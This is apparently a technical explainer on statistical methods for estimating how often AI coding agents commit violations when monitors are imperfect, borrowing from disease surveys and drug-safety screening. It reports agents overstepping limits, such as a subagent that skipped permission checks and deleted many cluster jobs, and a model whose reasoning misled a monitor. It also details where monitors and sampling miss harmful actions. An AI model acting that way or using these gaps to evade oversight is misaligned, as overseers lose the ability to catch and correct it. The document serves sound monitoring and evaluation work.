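OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. In March 2026 it said its monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of this traffic and had access to all of the agent's inputs and actions. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months the system had covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real run had reached the highest severity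 level.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. To stay at that number over even 10 million runs, the monitor can raise a moderate alert on at most one clean run in 10,000. At the example campaign's false-positive rate of 1%, it would have raised 100,000 false alarms.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This gives little information about violations that were hard to see, because employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and obvious misbehaviour is probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Treating employees as a second monitor in the capture–recapture formula would give an estimate of zero missed cases, even if the first monitor had missed less obvious violations.

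Anthropic's internal monitoring relied more on sampling. According to ai.rud.is, it covered all the outputs of some common agent software, 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools and about 0.02% of the rest. At a rate of 0.2% per call, the monitor has an 86% chance of examining at least one call in a run of 1,000, but still only a 0.2% chance of examining a particular harmful call. Sampling by call can therefore detect an agent that misbehaves for hours, but it will usually miss a single destructive command unless later calls show what happened.

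For evaluations, Anthropic had generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts, after the runs had ended. It has since added monitors that can stop a run and has extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of agents.

Random sampling works well for measuring fairly common behaviour but badly for finding rare incidents. If one training episode in 4,000 contains some kind of misconduct, a random sample of 100,000 would include about 25 cases, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of around 20%. In contrast, a random 1% of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have had only a 7% chance of including any of the seven incident runs. An automated reader can cover every transcript, but it repeats the same mistakes throughout, so people still need to read a random sample to find out what kinds of violation it misses.

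Both approaches also depend on having a transcript. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started subagents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against.

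## Correcting rates for missed and mistaken cases

Finding no severe events in 20,000 runs is weaker evidence if the monitor would have missed some of them. If the true event rate is *p* and the monitor has sensitivity *s*, it detects events at a rate of *sp*. The chance of detecting none in *n* runs is (1 − *sp*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3/(*sn*)

The tester therefore divides the ordinary zero-event bound by the sensitivity. For the example campaign, a sensitivity of 75% raises the bound from 1.5 to 2 in 10,000, and a sensitivity of 20% raises it to 7.5 in 10,000. The number of runs needed grows by the same factor, so a bound of one in 100,000 requires 400,000 clean runs at 75% sensitivity and 1.5 million at 20%.

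Disease surveys use the same correction. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the plan for a coronavirus survey of England, allowed for 476 tests in each local area and assumed that self-administered swabs would detect 65% of infections. If every test in an area was negative, researchers could rule out a prevalence above 1.2% there. With a perfect test, the limit would have been about 0.8%.

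Sensitivity may also change over a run. If the monitor caught only 40% of severe events after step 1,000, the bound on late events would rise from 0.25% to 0.63%.

The sensitivity is itself an estimate. Suppose the monitor caught 15 of 20 known violations in a test. The observed sensitivity is 75%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 51%. Combining a 97.5% limit for the sensitivity with a 97.5% limit for the event rate gives a bound of 3.6 in 10,000, with at least 95% confidence overall. If the monitor had caught 75 of 100, the bound would be 2.8 in 10,000.

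A less cautious method averages over the plausible sensitivities. Epitools, a set of online calculators for disease surveys, represents *x* successes in *n* trials as a Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1) distribution. For 15 catches out of 20, this gives Beta(16, 6) and an averaged bound of 2.1 in 10,000. The higher bound of 3.6 in 10,000 is safer for a release decision because it holds even if the monitor is much worse than it looked.

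### Correcting for false alarms

A monitor with a false-positive rate *f* also flags some clean runs. The expected share of runs it flags, *q*, is the sum of the true and false alarms:

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) because the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. The monitor in the example campaign flagged 215 of 20,000 runs, so *q* is 1.075%. With a sensitivity of 75%, the estimated number of milder violations depends almost entirely on the assumed false-positive rate.

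| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated violations in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 47 |
| 1.0% | 20 |
| 1.05% | 7 |
| 1.1% | −7 |

Using a false-positive rate of 1% gives the correct estimate, but using a rate 0.1 percentage points too high makes the estimate negative. To measure the rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 40,000 clean runs, twice as many as the whole campaign. Even if the rate were known exactly, the number of false alarms would still vary by chance by about 14 from one campaign to another, which would shift the estimate by 19 violations.

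Epitools' *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* warns that a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed error rates, but it doesn't prove them wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1.1% and no violations, the monitor would flag 220 runs on average, so 215 flags would be unremarkable even though they give a negative estimate. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did when correcting a language model's judgements. That paper also calculated intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the model's error rates. Without an interval, readers could mistake such a zero for evidence that there were no violations.

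An early antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a reanalysis that put the antibody test's false-positive rate between 0.2% and 1.2%. Given that range, the share of residents who had been infected could have been between zero and 2.1%.

For rare events, the practical solution is to have people check every flag. Reading the campaign's 215 flagged runs removes the 200 false alarms, and the tester can then divide the 15 confirmed violations by the detector's sensitivity, 0.75, to estimate a total of 20. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* likewise assumes no false positives in polio surveillance, because health workers follow every positive result through to confirmation.

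Unless people confirm the monitor's flags, even an agent that commits no violations would probably fail a strict test. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit when the judge is an imperfect language model. The method adds the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate to the ordinary sampling error. If the limit is one violation per 1,000 runs and the tester has measured the monitor's false-positive rate on 1,000 clean runs, an agent with no violations would pass a 20,000-run campaign only about 8% of the time. If people confirmed the flags, the upper bound on the same agent's violation rate would be 2 in 10,000, and it would pass easily.

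### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the monitor without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate separately. People read a random sample of runs, and the tester uses the monitor's errors in that sample to adjust its flag rate across all runs:

estimated event rate = flag rate in all runs + (event rate − flag rate) in the sample

If people read 1,000 of the campaign's 20,000 runs, each one stands for 20. Suppose the monitor flagged ten of them, but the readers found no violations. Those ten false alarms stand for 200 across the campaign. Subtracting them from the monitor's 215 flags gives an estimated total of 15 violations. One more false alarm in the sample would have made the estimate −5, and one violation missed by the monitor would have made it 35.

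The estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 62 violations. If the tester ignored the monitor and multiplied the number of violations in the sample by 20, the standard error would be about 19. Using the monitor makes the standard error about three times as large because nearly all of its flags are false alarms.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the monitor a weight chosen to minimise the error. For this campaign the best weight is about 0.07, which reduces the error by only 3% compared with ignoring the monitor. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using an automated judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The squared correlation between the campaign's raw flags and the true violations is 0.05, rising to 0.75 after people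 have confirmed the flags.

Once the flagged violations have been confirmed, only the missed ones remain to be estimated. A sample of 1,000 unflagged runs will probably contain none, in which case the correction and its usual standard error are both zero. The tester would then report exactly 15 violations with no apparent uncertainty, even though finding none in a sample of that size is compatible with up to 57 missed violations. An exact upper limit, such as this 57, is more appropriate here than a standard error.

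*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a set of 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. Each method labelled 2.5% of the transactions. A random sample of that size would include between five and six frauds on average. The 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true fraud rate 92% of the time. Intervals from three methods that used a model to choose which transactions to label did so only 63% to 82% of the time.

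The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so these methods were less likely to select them. Wu and colleagues suspect that estimates from samples without such cases understated both the fraud rate and the uncertainty. A tester who uses a monitor to select transcripts for human review faces the same risk, even with correct weights, if the sample contains only a few harmful actions.

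The number of violations among the labeled runs matters more than the number of labels. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to calculate anything, which is a sensible minimum for common outcomes. But 15 random runs from the campaign would have only a 1.5% chance of including at least one violation.

Adding known violations to the labelled sample gives it a different event rate from the full set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this difference biases the standard prediction-powered estimate, but not the Rogan–Gladen estimate, as long as the judge has the same error rates in both sets. A tester can therefore use the enriched sample to measure sensitivity, but shouldn't put it into the prediction-powered formula without weights.

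### Measuring a monitor's sensitivity

The easiest way to collect enough test cases is to create them. The tester can write violations into existing transcripts, or tell an agent to commit them, and count how many the monitor flags. But the result only covers the kinds of violation the tester thought of. Planted cases may also be too obvious. An agent told to delete someone's files might delete them immediately, while an agent that decides to do it on its own might first spend hundreds of steps explaining why the deletion is allowed.

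Real incidents avoid that problem, but they are few, and developers often design monitors with those incidents in mind. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its 2026 incidents, but it had built them in response to the first three, so this was not an independent test of how they would perform on new incidents.

Known incidents also tend to be easy to detect. Suppose half of all violations are easy ones that the monitor catches 95% of the time, and half are hard ones that it catches 5% of the time. The monitor's overall sensitivity is 50%. But 95% of the violations it finds are easy ones, so a tester who ran it again on those cases would measure a sensitivity of about 90%.

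A random audit has neither bias, but 1,000 random runs from the campaign would contain only one violation on average. An audit of flagged runs contains more violations but leaves out the ones the monitor missed. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* explains that medical researchers often have the same incomplete data because doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only after at least one positive test.

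Capture–recapture with a second monitor gives another estimate, but it will be too high if both monitors tend to miss the same cases.

The Anthropic incidents show how much sensitivity can vary between cases. The offline monitor, which Mythos 5's reasoning misled, flagged about 1% of that model's actions but about half of Opus 4.7's during its attack. A different classifier, which checks an agent's actions before they run in Anthropic's coding tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. These figures are shares of actions, so they don't give the chance of catching a whole run. Still, a tester who validated either monitor on just one of these incidents could have badly misjudged its sensitivity on another.

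A single sensitivity figure is therefore an average over a particular mix of cases. With the easy and hard violations described above, dividing the zero-event bound by the average sensitivity of 50% gives 3 in 10,000. If every severe event were a hard one, the correct bound would be 30 in 10,000. It is safer to report a separate bound for each kind of event, or to use the lowest sensitivity measured for any of them.

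A monitor's sensitivity can also differ between agents, which makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose a monitor catches 15 of an old agent's 20 violations but only 12 of a new agent's 30, because the new agent hides them better. Dividing both counts by the old sensitivity of 75% gives estimates of 20 and 16, so the new agent appears safer even though it commits more violations.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal when language models graded answers to exam-style questions. On biology questions, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *s* − *f*, so a small value greatly magnifies any error. Using one model's calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A tester comparing two versions of an agent should measure the monitor's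 sensitivity on each.

### Defects that a production judge failed to report

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how many problems an automated judge caught in a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated varied conversations in English and Mandarin, most with five to nine customer messages. People then read the full transcripts and tool calls, and recorded a pattern only when the same problem appeared in several conversations or settings.

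In one batch, the automated system caught two of the nine patterns that people found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, it flagged none of the 23 defects that people confirmed (0%, 95% interval 0% to 14%). The "one in five" in the paper's title comes from a pooled estimate of about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat only as a rough guide because the batches counted different things.

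The judge did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language. It rarely caught problems that depended on earlier turns:

- the agent believed the cart contained something the customer had not ordered
- a customer's explicit confirmation failed to place the order
- the agent lost track of which offer "confirm my order" referred to after the customer had asked other questions
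- a request for human help continued to block the conversation after the customer withdrew it

In long agent runs, whether an action is harmful depends even more on earlier context. Deleting a file may be harmless unless the user asked the agent 800 steps earlier to keep it, and a monitor that reads one action at a time can't take that request into account.

But the zero in the second batch doesn't measure what the judge noticed, because the system's pass-or-fail decision ignored the judge's scores. The system failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes caused the system to fail a conversation. Of the notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because its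 scoring form had no suitable category.

Most of the judge's notes concerned problems across turns, which partly undermines the claim that it can't detect them. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how many of the 125 notes were correct, so the notes don't prove that it detects them well. A tester should measure sensitivity at the point that determines whether a person reads the run, because a violation described only in a comment nobody reads is, in practice, missed.

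The test conversations also contained a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary customer traffic would, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, although the arithmetic does. When a monitor flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true rate. The zero-event bound helps only if the tester knows that the sensitivity is above some minimum, because if the sensitivity could be zero, no number of unflagged runs can rule out even a high rate.

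### When reviewers are wrong

Human confirmation removes false alarms only if reviewers judge correctly. Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing flags after its reviewers wrongly dismissed some on flawed training environments. Wrongly dismissing flagged transcripts would likewise lower the sensitivity of the whole process. If the monitor catches 75% of violations and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 67.5%, and the campaign's zero-event bound rises to 2.2 in 10,000.

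In *double reading*, two people judge the same transcript without seeing each other's verdict or the monitor's. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators do this for 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

| | Second annotator: defect | Second annotator: no defect |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: defect | 8 | 7 |
| First annotator: no defect | 1 | 64 |

They agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. But most conversations had no defect, so they would have agreed often even if they had assigned their labels at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

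κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator reports a defect. Chance agreement was 74%, which gives a kappa of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.33 to 0.83, because there were so few defects.

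The overlap between the two annotators' flags is more informative for a safety test. The second annotator flagged only eight of the 15 conversations that the first did (53%). On review, seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed. A single careful reader can therefore miss many defects even in short conversations, and the accuracy of a sensitivity estimate based on that reader's labels depends on the accuracy of the labels.

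Simple agreement becomes almost meaningless as events get rarer. If two readers each found a random half of the campaign's 20 violations and made no false accusations, they would agree on about 99.95% of runs. A monitor that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect reader on 99.9%. Kappa is more useful because it would be about 0.5 for the two readers and zero for the monitor, but the tester should still report how many violations each reader found and how many both found.

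The correction is needed even when the judge and the human raters agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect.

Reading all 215 flagged runs twice is practical, but doing the same in larger campaigns would take a lot of work. The tester can instead have a second person read a random 50 of the 200 dismissed runs. If that person finds one real violation, it represents four, so the estimated number of violations among the flagged runs rises from 15 to 19. Dividing by the monitor's 75% sensitivity gives a total of about 25. A second violation in the same 50 would raise the total to about 31, so a tester who finds any wrongly dismissed violations should have someone read the remaining 150.

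## Finding which conditions go with harmful behaviour

An event rate averages over every condition in the campaign. To lower it, a developer needs to know whether violations are more common with a particular model version, tool or type of scenario, or after a context compaction. Drug regulators look for similar patterns using worse data than most AI testers have.

### How drug regulators screen reports

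Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects, each naming a drug and a reaction. The regulators usually don't know how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported, so they can't calculate the risk. Instead, they check whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*.

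The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that reports about other drugs show how often a reaction turns up anyway, because they cover a wide range of products, most of them unrelated to the reaction. When a drug–reaction pair exceeds a set threshold, regulators call the excess a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and someone decides whether to examine the individual reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word "signal" on its own for evidence that someone has judged strong enough to justify further checks.

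Without a count of users, the method can flag the safer of two drugs as the more dangerous one. Suppose a database has 100 reports about drug A, 10 of them of liver injury, and 1,000 about drug B, 50 of them of liver injury. A looks worse because liver injury makes up 10% of its reports and only 5% of B's. But if ten million people take A, 100,000 take B, and doctors report every case, the injury affects one in a million people on A and one in 2,000 on B. If doctors also reported 900 headaches caused by A, liver injury would fall to 1% of A's reports and A would no longer stand out, even though the number of liver injuries would be the same.

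Testers need a record of every run, including the clean ones, to calculate the risk directly. With only the flagged transcripts, they have the same problem as the regulators.

### Four measures of an excess

The table divides the example campaign's 15 milder violations by whether the run had a context compaction at any point.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compacted runs | *a* = 6 | *b* = 1,994 | 2,000 |
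| Other runs | *c* = 9 | *d* = 17,991 | 18,000 |

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the *proportional reporting ratio* using British reports:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

In the campaign, the same formula gives an ordinary risk ratio because *a* + *b* is the number of compacted runs, whereas in a drug database it is the number of reports about the drug. The risk is 0.3% in compacted runs and 0.05% in the others, a ratio of 6 (95% interval 2.1 to 16.8).

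The *reporting odds ratio* is *ad*/*bc*. It is also 6.0 here, because the two formulas nearly agree when events are rare. In the liver example, where the injury makes up a larger share of the reports, the first formula gives 2 and the reporting odds ratio is 2.1.

The other two measures start from an expected count. If compaction made no difference, compacted runs would contain violations in proportion to their number:

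*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 2,000 × 15/20,000 = 1.5

Six observed violations against 1.5 expected gives a ratio of 4. This is lower than 6 because the expected count comes from the whole campaign, including the compacted runs. The *information component*, or IC, is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so it is 2 here. An IC of zero means no excess, and each additional point means the ratio has doubled.

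These ratios are unreliable when counts are small. If the agent used a tool in only 20 runs and one of them contained a violation, the expected count would be 0.015 and the ratio 67. One violation is very weak evidence, but a list ranked by the raw ratio would put this tool far above compaction.

*Shrinkage* pulls such estimates towards no effect, most strongly where there is least data. The usual version for the IC adds half an event to both counts:

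IC = log<sub>2</sub>[(*N* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)]

where *N* is the observed count. For compaction this is log<sub>2</sub>(6.5/2), or about 1.7. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of reports about an eye drug, gives an approximate lower 95% limit:

IC − 3.3(*N* + 0.5)<sup>−1/2</sup> − 2(*N* + 0.5)<sup>−3/2</sup>

It treats a pair as a potential signal if this limit is above zero and there are at least three reports.

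| Condition | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Shrunken IC | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used in 20 runs | 1 | 0.015 | 67 | 2.9 | 1.54 | −2.24 |
| Tool used in 400 runs | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Compaction | 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.3 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Compaction, in a campaign ten times larger | 60 | 15 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.96 | 1.54 |

The obscure tool drops from first place to last. Shrinkage barely changes the ratio in the larger campaign, because the added half is small compared with 60 violations.

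Adding a half is a convention. The *empirical Bayes geometric mean*, or EBGM, instead learns from the data how much to shrink. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) developed the approach for US drug reports, where a table of all drugs and reactions has millions of cells, most with a count of 0 or 1. The model assumes that each count is Poisson with mean λ*E*, where λ is the pair's true ratio of observed to expected events. It fits a prior distribution for λ, a mixture of two gamma distributions, to the whole table. The observed count then updates that prior for each pair, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of the result:

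EBGM = exp(E[ln λ | *N*])

where E[ ] means the average over the updated distribution. If most pairs in the table have ratios near 1, the fitted prior pulls a surprising pair strongly towards 1.

Fifteen violations are too few to fit such a prior, so we illustrate the calculation with a simple gamma prior of shape 0.5 and rate 0.5. The updated distribution for compaction has shape 6.5 and rate 2. Its mean is 3.25, which is the shrunken ratio in the table, and its geometric mean is 3.0. Its 5% point, known as the EB05, is 1.5.

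Cutroneo and colleagues report that analysts using the EBGM commonly require an EB05 of at least 2, a test compaction would fail. It would pass the test Evans and colleagues used, which requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (here it is 11.9). In its guideline, the European Medicines Agency concludes from comparative studies that the choice of threshold affects performance far more than the choice of statistic. A tester can therefore use whichever measure is easiest to explain, but should fix the threshold before looking at the results.

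### Comparing runs that have reached the same step

Run length could explain some of the sixfold risk in compacted runs, because the agent's software compacts only long runs, and these have more steps in which something can go wrong. In the example campaign, the hazard is also higher late in a run. Compaction itself may also contribute. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 transcript, after the first compaction the model almost stopped acknowledging that its actions might affect real systems.

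A fair comparison needs runs that have reached the same step, some with a compaction and some without. Both kinds can exist because compaction depends on the amount of text, so an agent that receives short tool results may pass step 1,000 without one. The next table shows one way the campaign's violations could have been distributed, with each run classified by whether a compaction had happened before the interval began.

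| Steps | Compacted runs at risk | Violations | Risk | Other runs at risk | Violations | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | 0 | 0 | – | 20,000 | 3 | 0.015% |
| 251–500 | 0 | 0 | – | 9,000 | 2 | 0.022% |
| 501–1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

In both intervals where a comparison is possible, the risk is the same with and without compaction. Compacted runs made up a quarter of the runs at risk in the third interval, which had four violations, and five-sixths in the last, which had six. Their expected count is now 1 + 5 = 6, which matches the number observed. The shrunken IC therefore falls from 1.7 to zero, because run length accounts for the entire excess.

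This doesn't show that compaction is safe. The combined risk ratio for the last two intervals is 1, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 4.7, because only four violations happened in uncompacted runs after step 500. If the software had compacted every run before step 1,000, there would have been no uncompacted runs to compare against in the last interval.

Another error arises when runs stop at their first violation and those that stop before compaction are counted as uncompacted. For example, 10,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps might each have a 0.1% risk of a violation in each half. By step 500, ten runs have had a violation and stopped. The software then compacts half of the remaining 9,990, which has no effect on their risk. Five of the 4,995 compacted runs later have a violation, as do five of the 4,995 others. The compacted group's rate is 5 in 4,995, or 0.1%, while the uncompacted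 group, which includes the ten stopped runs, has a rate of 15 in 5,005, or 0.3%, so compaction appears to prevent two-thirds of violations.

Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*. A patient who starts a drug six months after diagnosis must have survived those six months. If a study counts the patient as treated from diagnosis, it credits the drug with a period in which no treated patient could have died. The bias remains even when the outcome is rare. In this example, the false reduction would still be about two-thirds if the risk in each half were one in a million.

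More exposure made compaction look dangerous, while immortal time would make it look protective, so a tester can't assume that the naive ratio is too high. A tester can correct both errors by changing a run's status from uncompacted to compacted at the step where the compaction happens, as the logistic hazard model does with its separate row for each step.

Tool availability and tool use need separate analysis, because availability is usually settled before the run starts, while use depends on how the run goes. A stuck agent may try every tool it has, so if stuck agents also commit more violations, every tool would be linked to violations. Some links are also true by definition. If an agent can delete files only through the command line, every run in which it deletes a file will include command-line use.

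### Timing after a compaction

If compactions trigger violations by removing an instruction from the model's working text, the violations should tend to come soon after a compaction. Drug-safety analysts look for similar patterns with *time-to-onset* methods. They compare the delays between treatment and a reaction with the delays they would expect if the two were unrelated, or with the delays for other reactions to the same drug. A cluster of short delays suggests a link, though some drugs cause harm only after years of use.

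Suppose the campaign's compacted runs contained 1.2 million steps after their compactions, 100,000 of them within the first 50 steps. If the timing were unrelated, about one in twelve of the later violations would fall in those first 50 steps, and the probability of finding three of the six there would be about 1%. Because this test uses only compacted runs, it separates the effect of compaction from the difference between short and long runs. It could miss a slower effect, such as a lost instruction that matters only when the agent reaches a particular file 400 steps later.

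*Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) reviews 15 methods for healthcare databases, several of which adapt well to agents. These databases resemble a tester's logs more than voluntary reports do, because they usually record who received a drug and not just who fell ill. *Self-controlled* designs compare the same person at different times. For an agent, the tester would compare the violation rate before and after compaction within the same runs, which controls for fixed differences between runs, such as whether the task is possible. *Sequence symmetry analysis* takes people who had both the drug and the reaction and counts how often each came first.

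All six violations in the compacted runs came after the compaction. But violations became more common later in the campaign anyway, and a tester using either method would mistake that trend for an effect of compaction unless they adjusted for it.

### Testing many conditions

If neither compaction nor run length affected violations, a violation rate as high as the one in compacted runs would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. That is strong evidence if compaction was the only condition tested. If the tester screened 40 unrelated conditions, there was about a 9% chance that at least one would look this unusual.

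The *Bonferroni correction* divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 conditions each needs a probability (a *p-value*) below 0.125%. This keeps the chance of even one false signal below 5%, but it misses more real ones. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false signals among those reported. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with *k* × 5%/40, and keeps everything up to the last one that is at or below its threshold.

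| Condition | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model version | 0.04% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Administrator access | 0.09% | 0.125% | 0.25% |
| Compaction | 0.225% | 0.125% | 0.375% |
| Web browser available | 1.2% | 0.125% | 0.5% |

If no later condition passes its limit, Benjamini–Hochberg reports the first three conditions and Bonferroni reports only the first two. Both corrections guard only against false positives caused by chance. Compaction passes Benjamini–Hochberg even though run length explains its entire excess of harmful behaviour. A larger campaign would have given it a smaller *p*-value without correcting for run length.

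Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, examine whether drug regulators should correct for multiple comparisons at all. Not correcting is defensible when a false signal takes only a few hours to review and missing a real one could lead to deaths. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics for resistant infections, does correct, adding a Benjamini–Hochberg test to the older minimums of three cases, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared statistic of 4. The European Medicines Agency's guideline recommends limiting false signals by requiring more reports rather than a larger excess over the expected number, because a real reaction may raise the risk only modestly.

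When an agent test has 15 violations, reading them all takes little time, so the tester can examine every condition that stands out and use the correction for multiple testing to decide which to examine first. The tester should still report how many conditions were tested, so that readers can judge how surprising the strongest association is.

### Choosing how finely to classify behaviour

A tester must also decide how broadly to define each type of violation. Narrow categories contain too few violations to show a pattern, and unrelated behaviour in broad ones can dilute it. Testers have no standard dictionary of agents' misbehaviour, but drug regulators have one that groups drug reactions at several levels of detail. According to the guideline, screening at the second-finest level works well.

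The *tree-based scan statistic*, another of the methods in Arnaud's review, tests every level at once. Suppose half of the campaign's runs of each scenario used a newer version of the model. If the versions were equally risky, each violation would be equally likely to come from either. For a category with *n* violations, *c* of them from the newer version and *E* = *n*/2 expected, the score is

*c* ln(*c*/*E*) + (*n* − *c*) ln[(*n* − *c*)/(*n* − *E*)]

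with the score set to zero when *c* is no higher than expected.

| Category | Violations | From the newer version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | 15 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Unauthorised access | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| – using a password it found | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| – getting round a block | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Changing data | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Contacting outside machines | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The middle level, unauthorised access, shows the strongest evidence of a difference between the versions. If each case were equally likely to come from either version, the chance of all eight cases of unauthorised access coming from the newer one would be one in 256. The chance of a total of at least 11 out of 15 would be 6%. The chance for the password category would be one in 32, which would not remain significant after correcting for testing several categories.

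To account for searching the whole tree, the tester randomly reassigns the versions thousands of times and records the highest score in the tree each time. A score of 5.5 or more appears in about 0.4% of reassignments, so the excess is unlikely to be a chance result of searching many categories. This method is less conservative than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for the overlap between categories. For example, a violation that involves a found password also counts as unauthorised access, so the tests for those two categories are not independent.

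The tester has to reassign conditions in the same way they varied across the runs. Both versions ran every scenario equally often, so the test comparing them is valid even if all eight cases came from one scenario. If a tool is available in only 40 scenarios, the tester should reassign it among whole scenarios. Otherwise, a single scenario that produced five violations could make the tool look dangerous.

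### How well the screens work for drugs

Evans and colleagues tried their method on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in Britain. It produced 481 signals, of which 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation. The high share of known effects is encouraging, although doctors may report a side effect more readily when they expect it.

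The 13% resemble the tools that a stuck agent tries. People take heart drugs because they have heart disease, so heart attacks appear in the reports whether or not the drugs cause them.

A larger study, the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), applied the PRR retrospectively to reports on 191 products to test whether screening would have given earlier warnings. Regulators had added 405 medically important reactions to the official information for these products between 2003 and 2007.

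| Result of PRR screening | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found earlier than by existing methods | 217 | 54% |
| Found later | 79 | 20% |
| Not found during the study | 109 | 27% |

The early warnings came 2.45 years sooner on average. To get them, reviewers would have had to assess 1,561 drug–reaction pairs, about seven for each early warning. That is a modest workload for so much extra time, but the method missed more than a quarter of the reactions. The study concluded that the method should supplement existing ones, not replace them.

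Coste (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, found 25 studies that had measured the methods' performance on routinely collected health data. No method was superior across all drugs and outcomes, and only ten studies broke their results down by drug and outcome. The methods' precision tends to fall the longer a drug has been on the market. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this partly to the growing volume and variety of reports, and to publicity that changes what people report.

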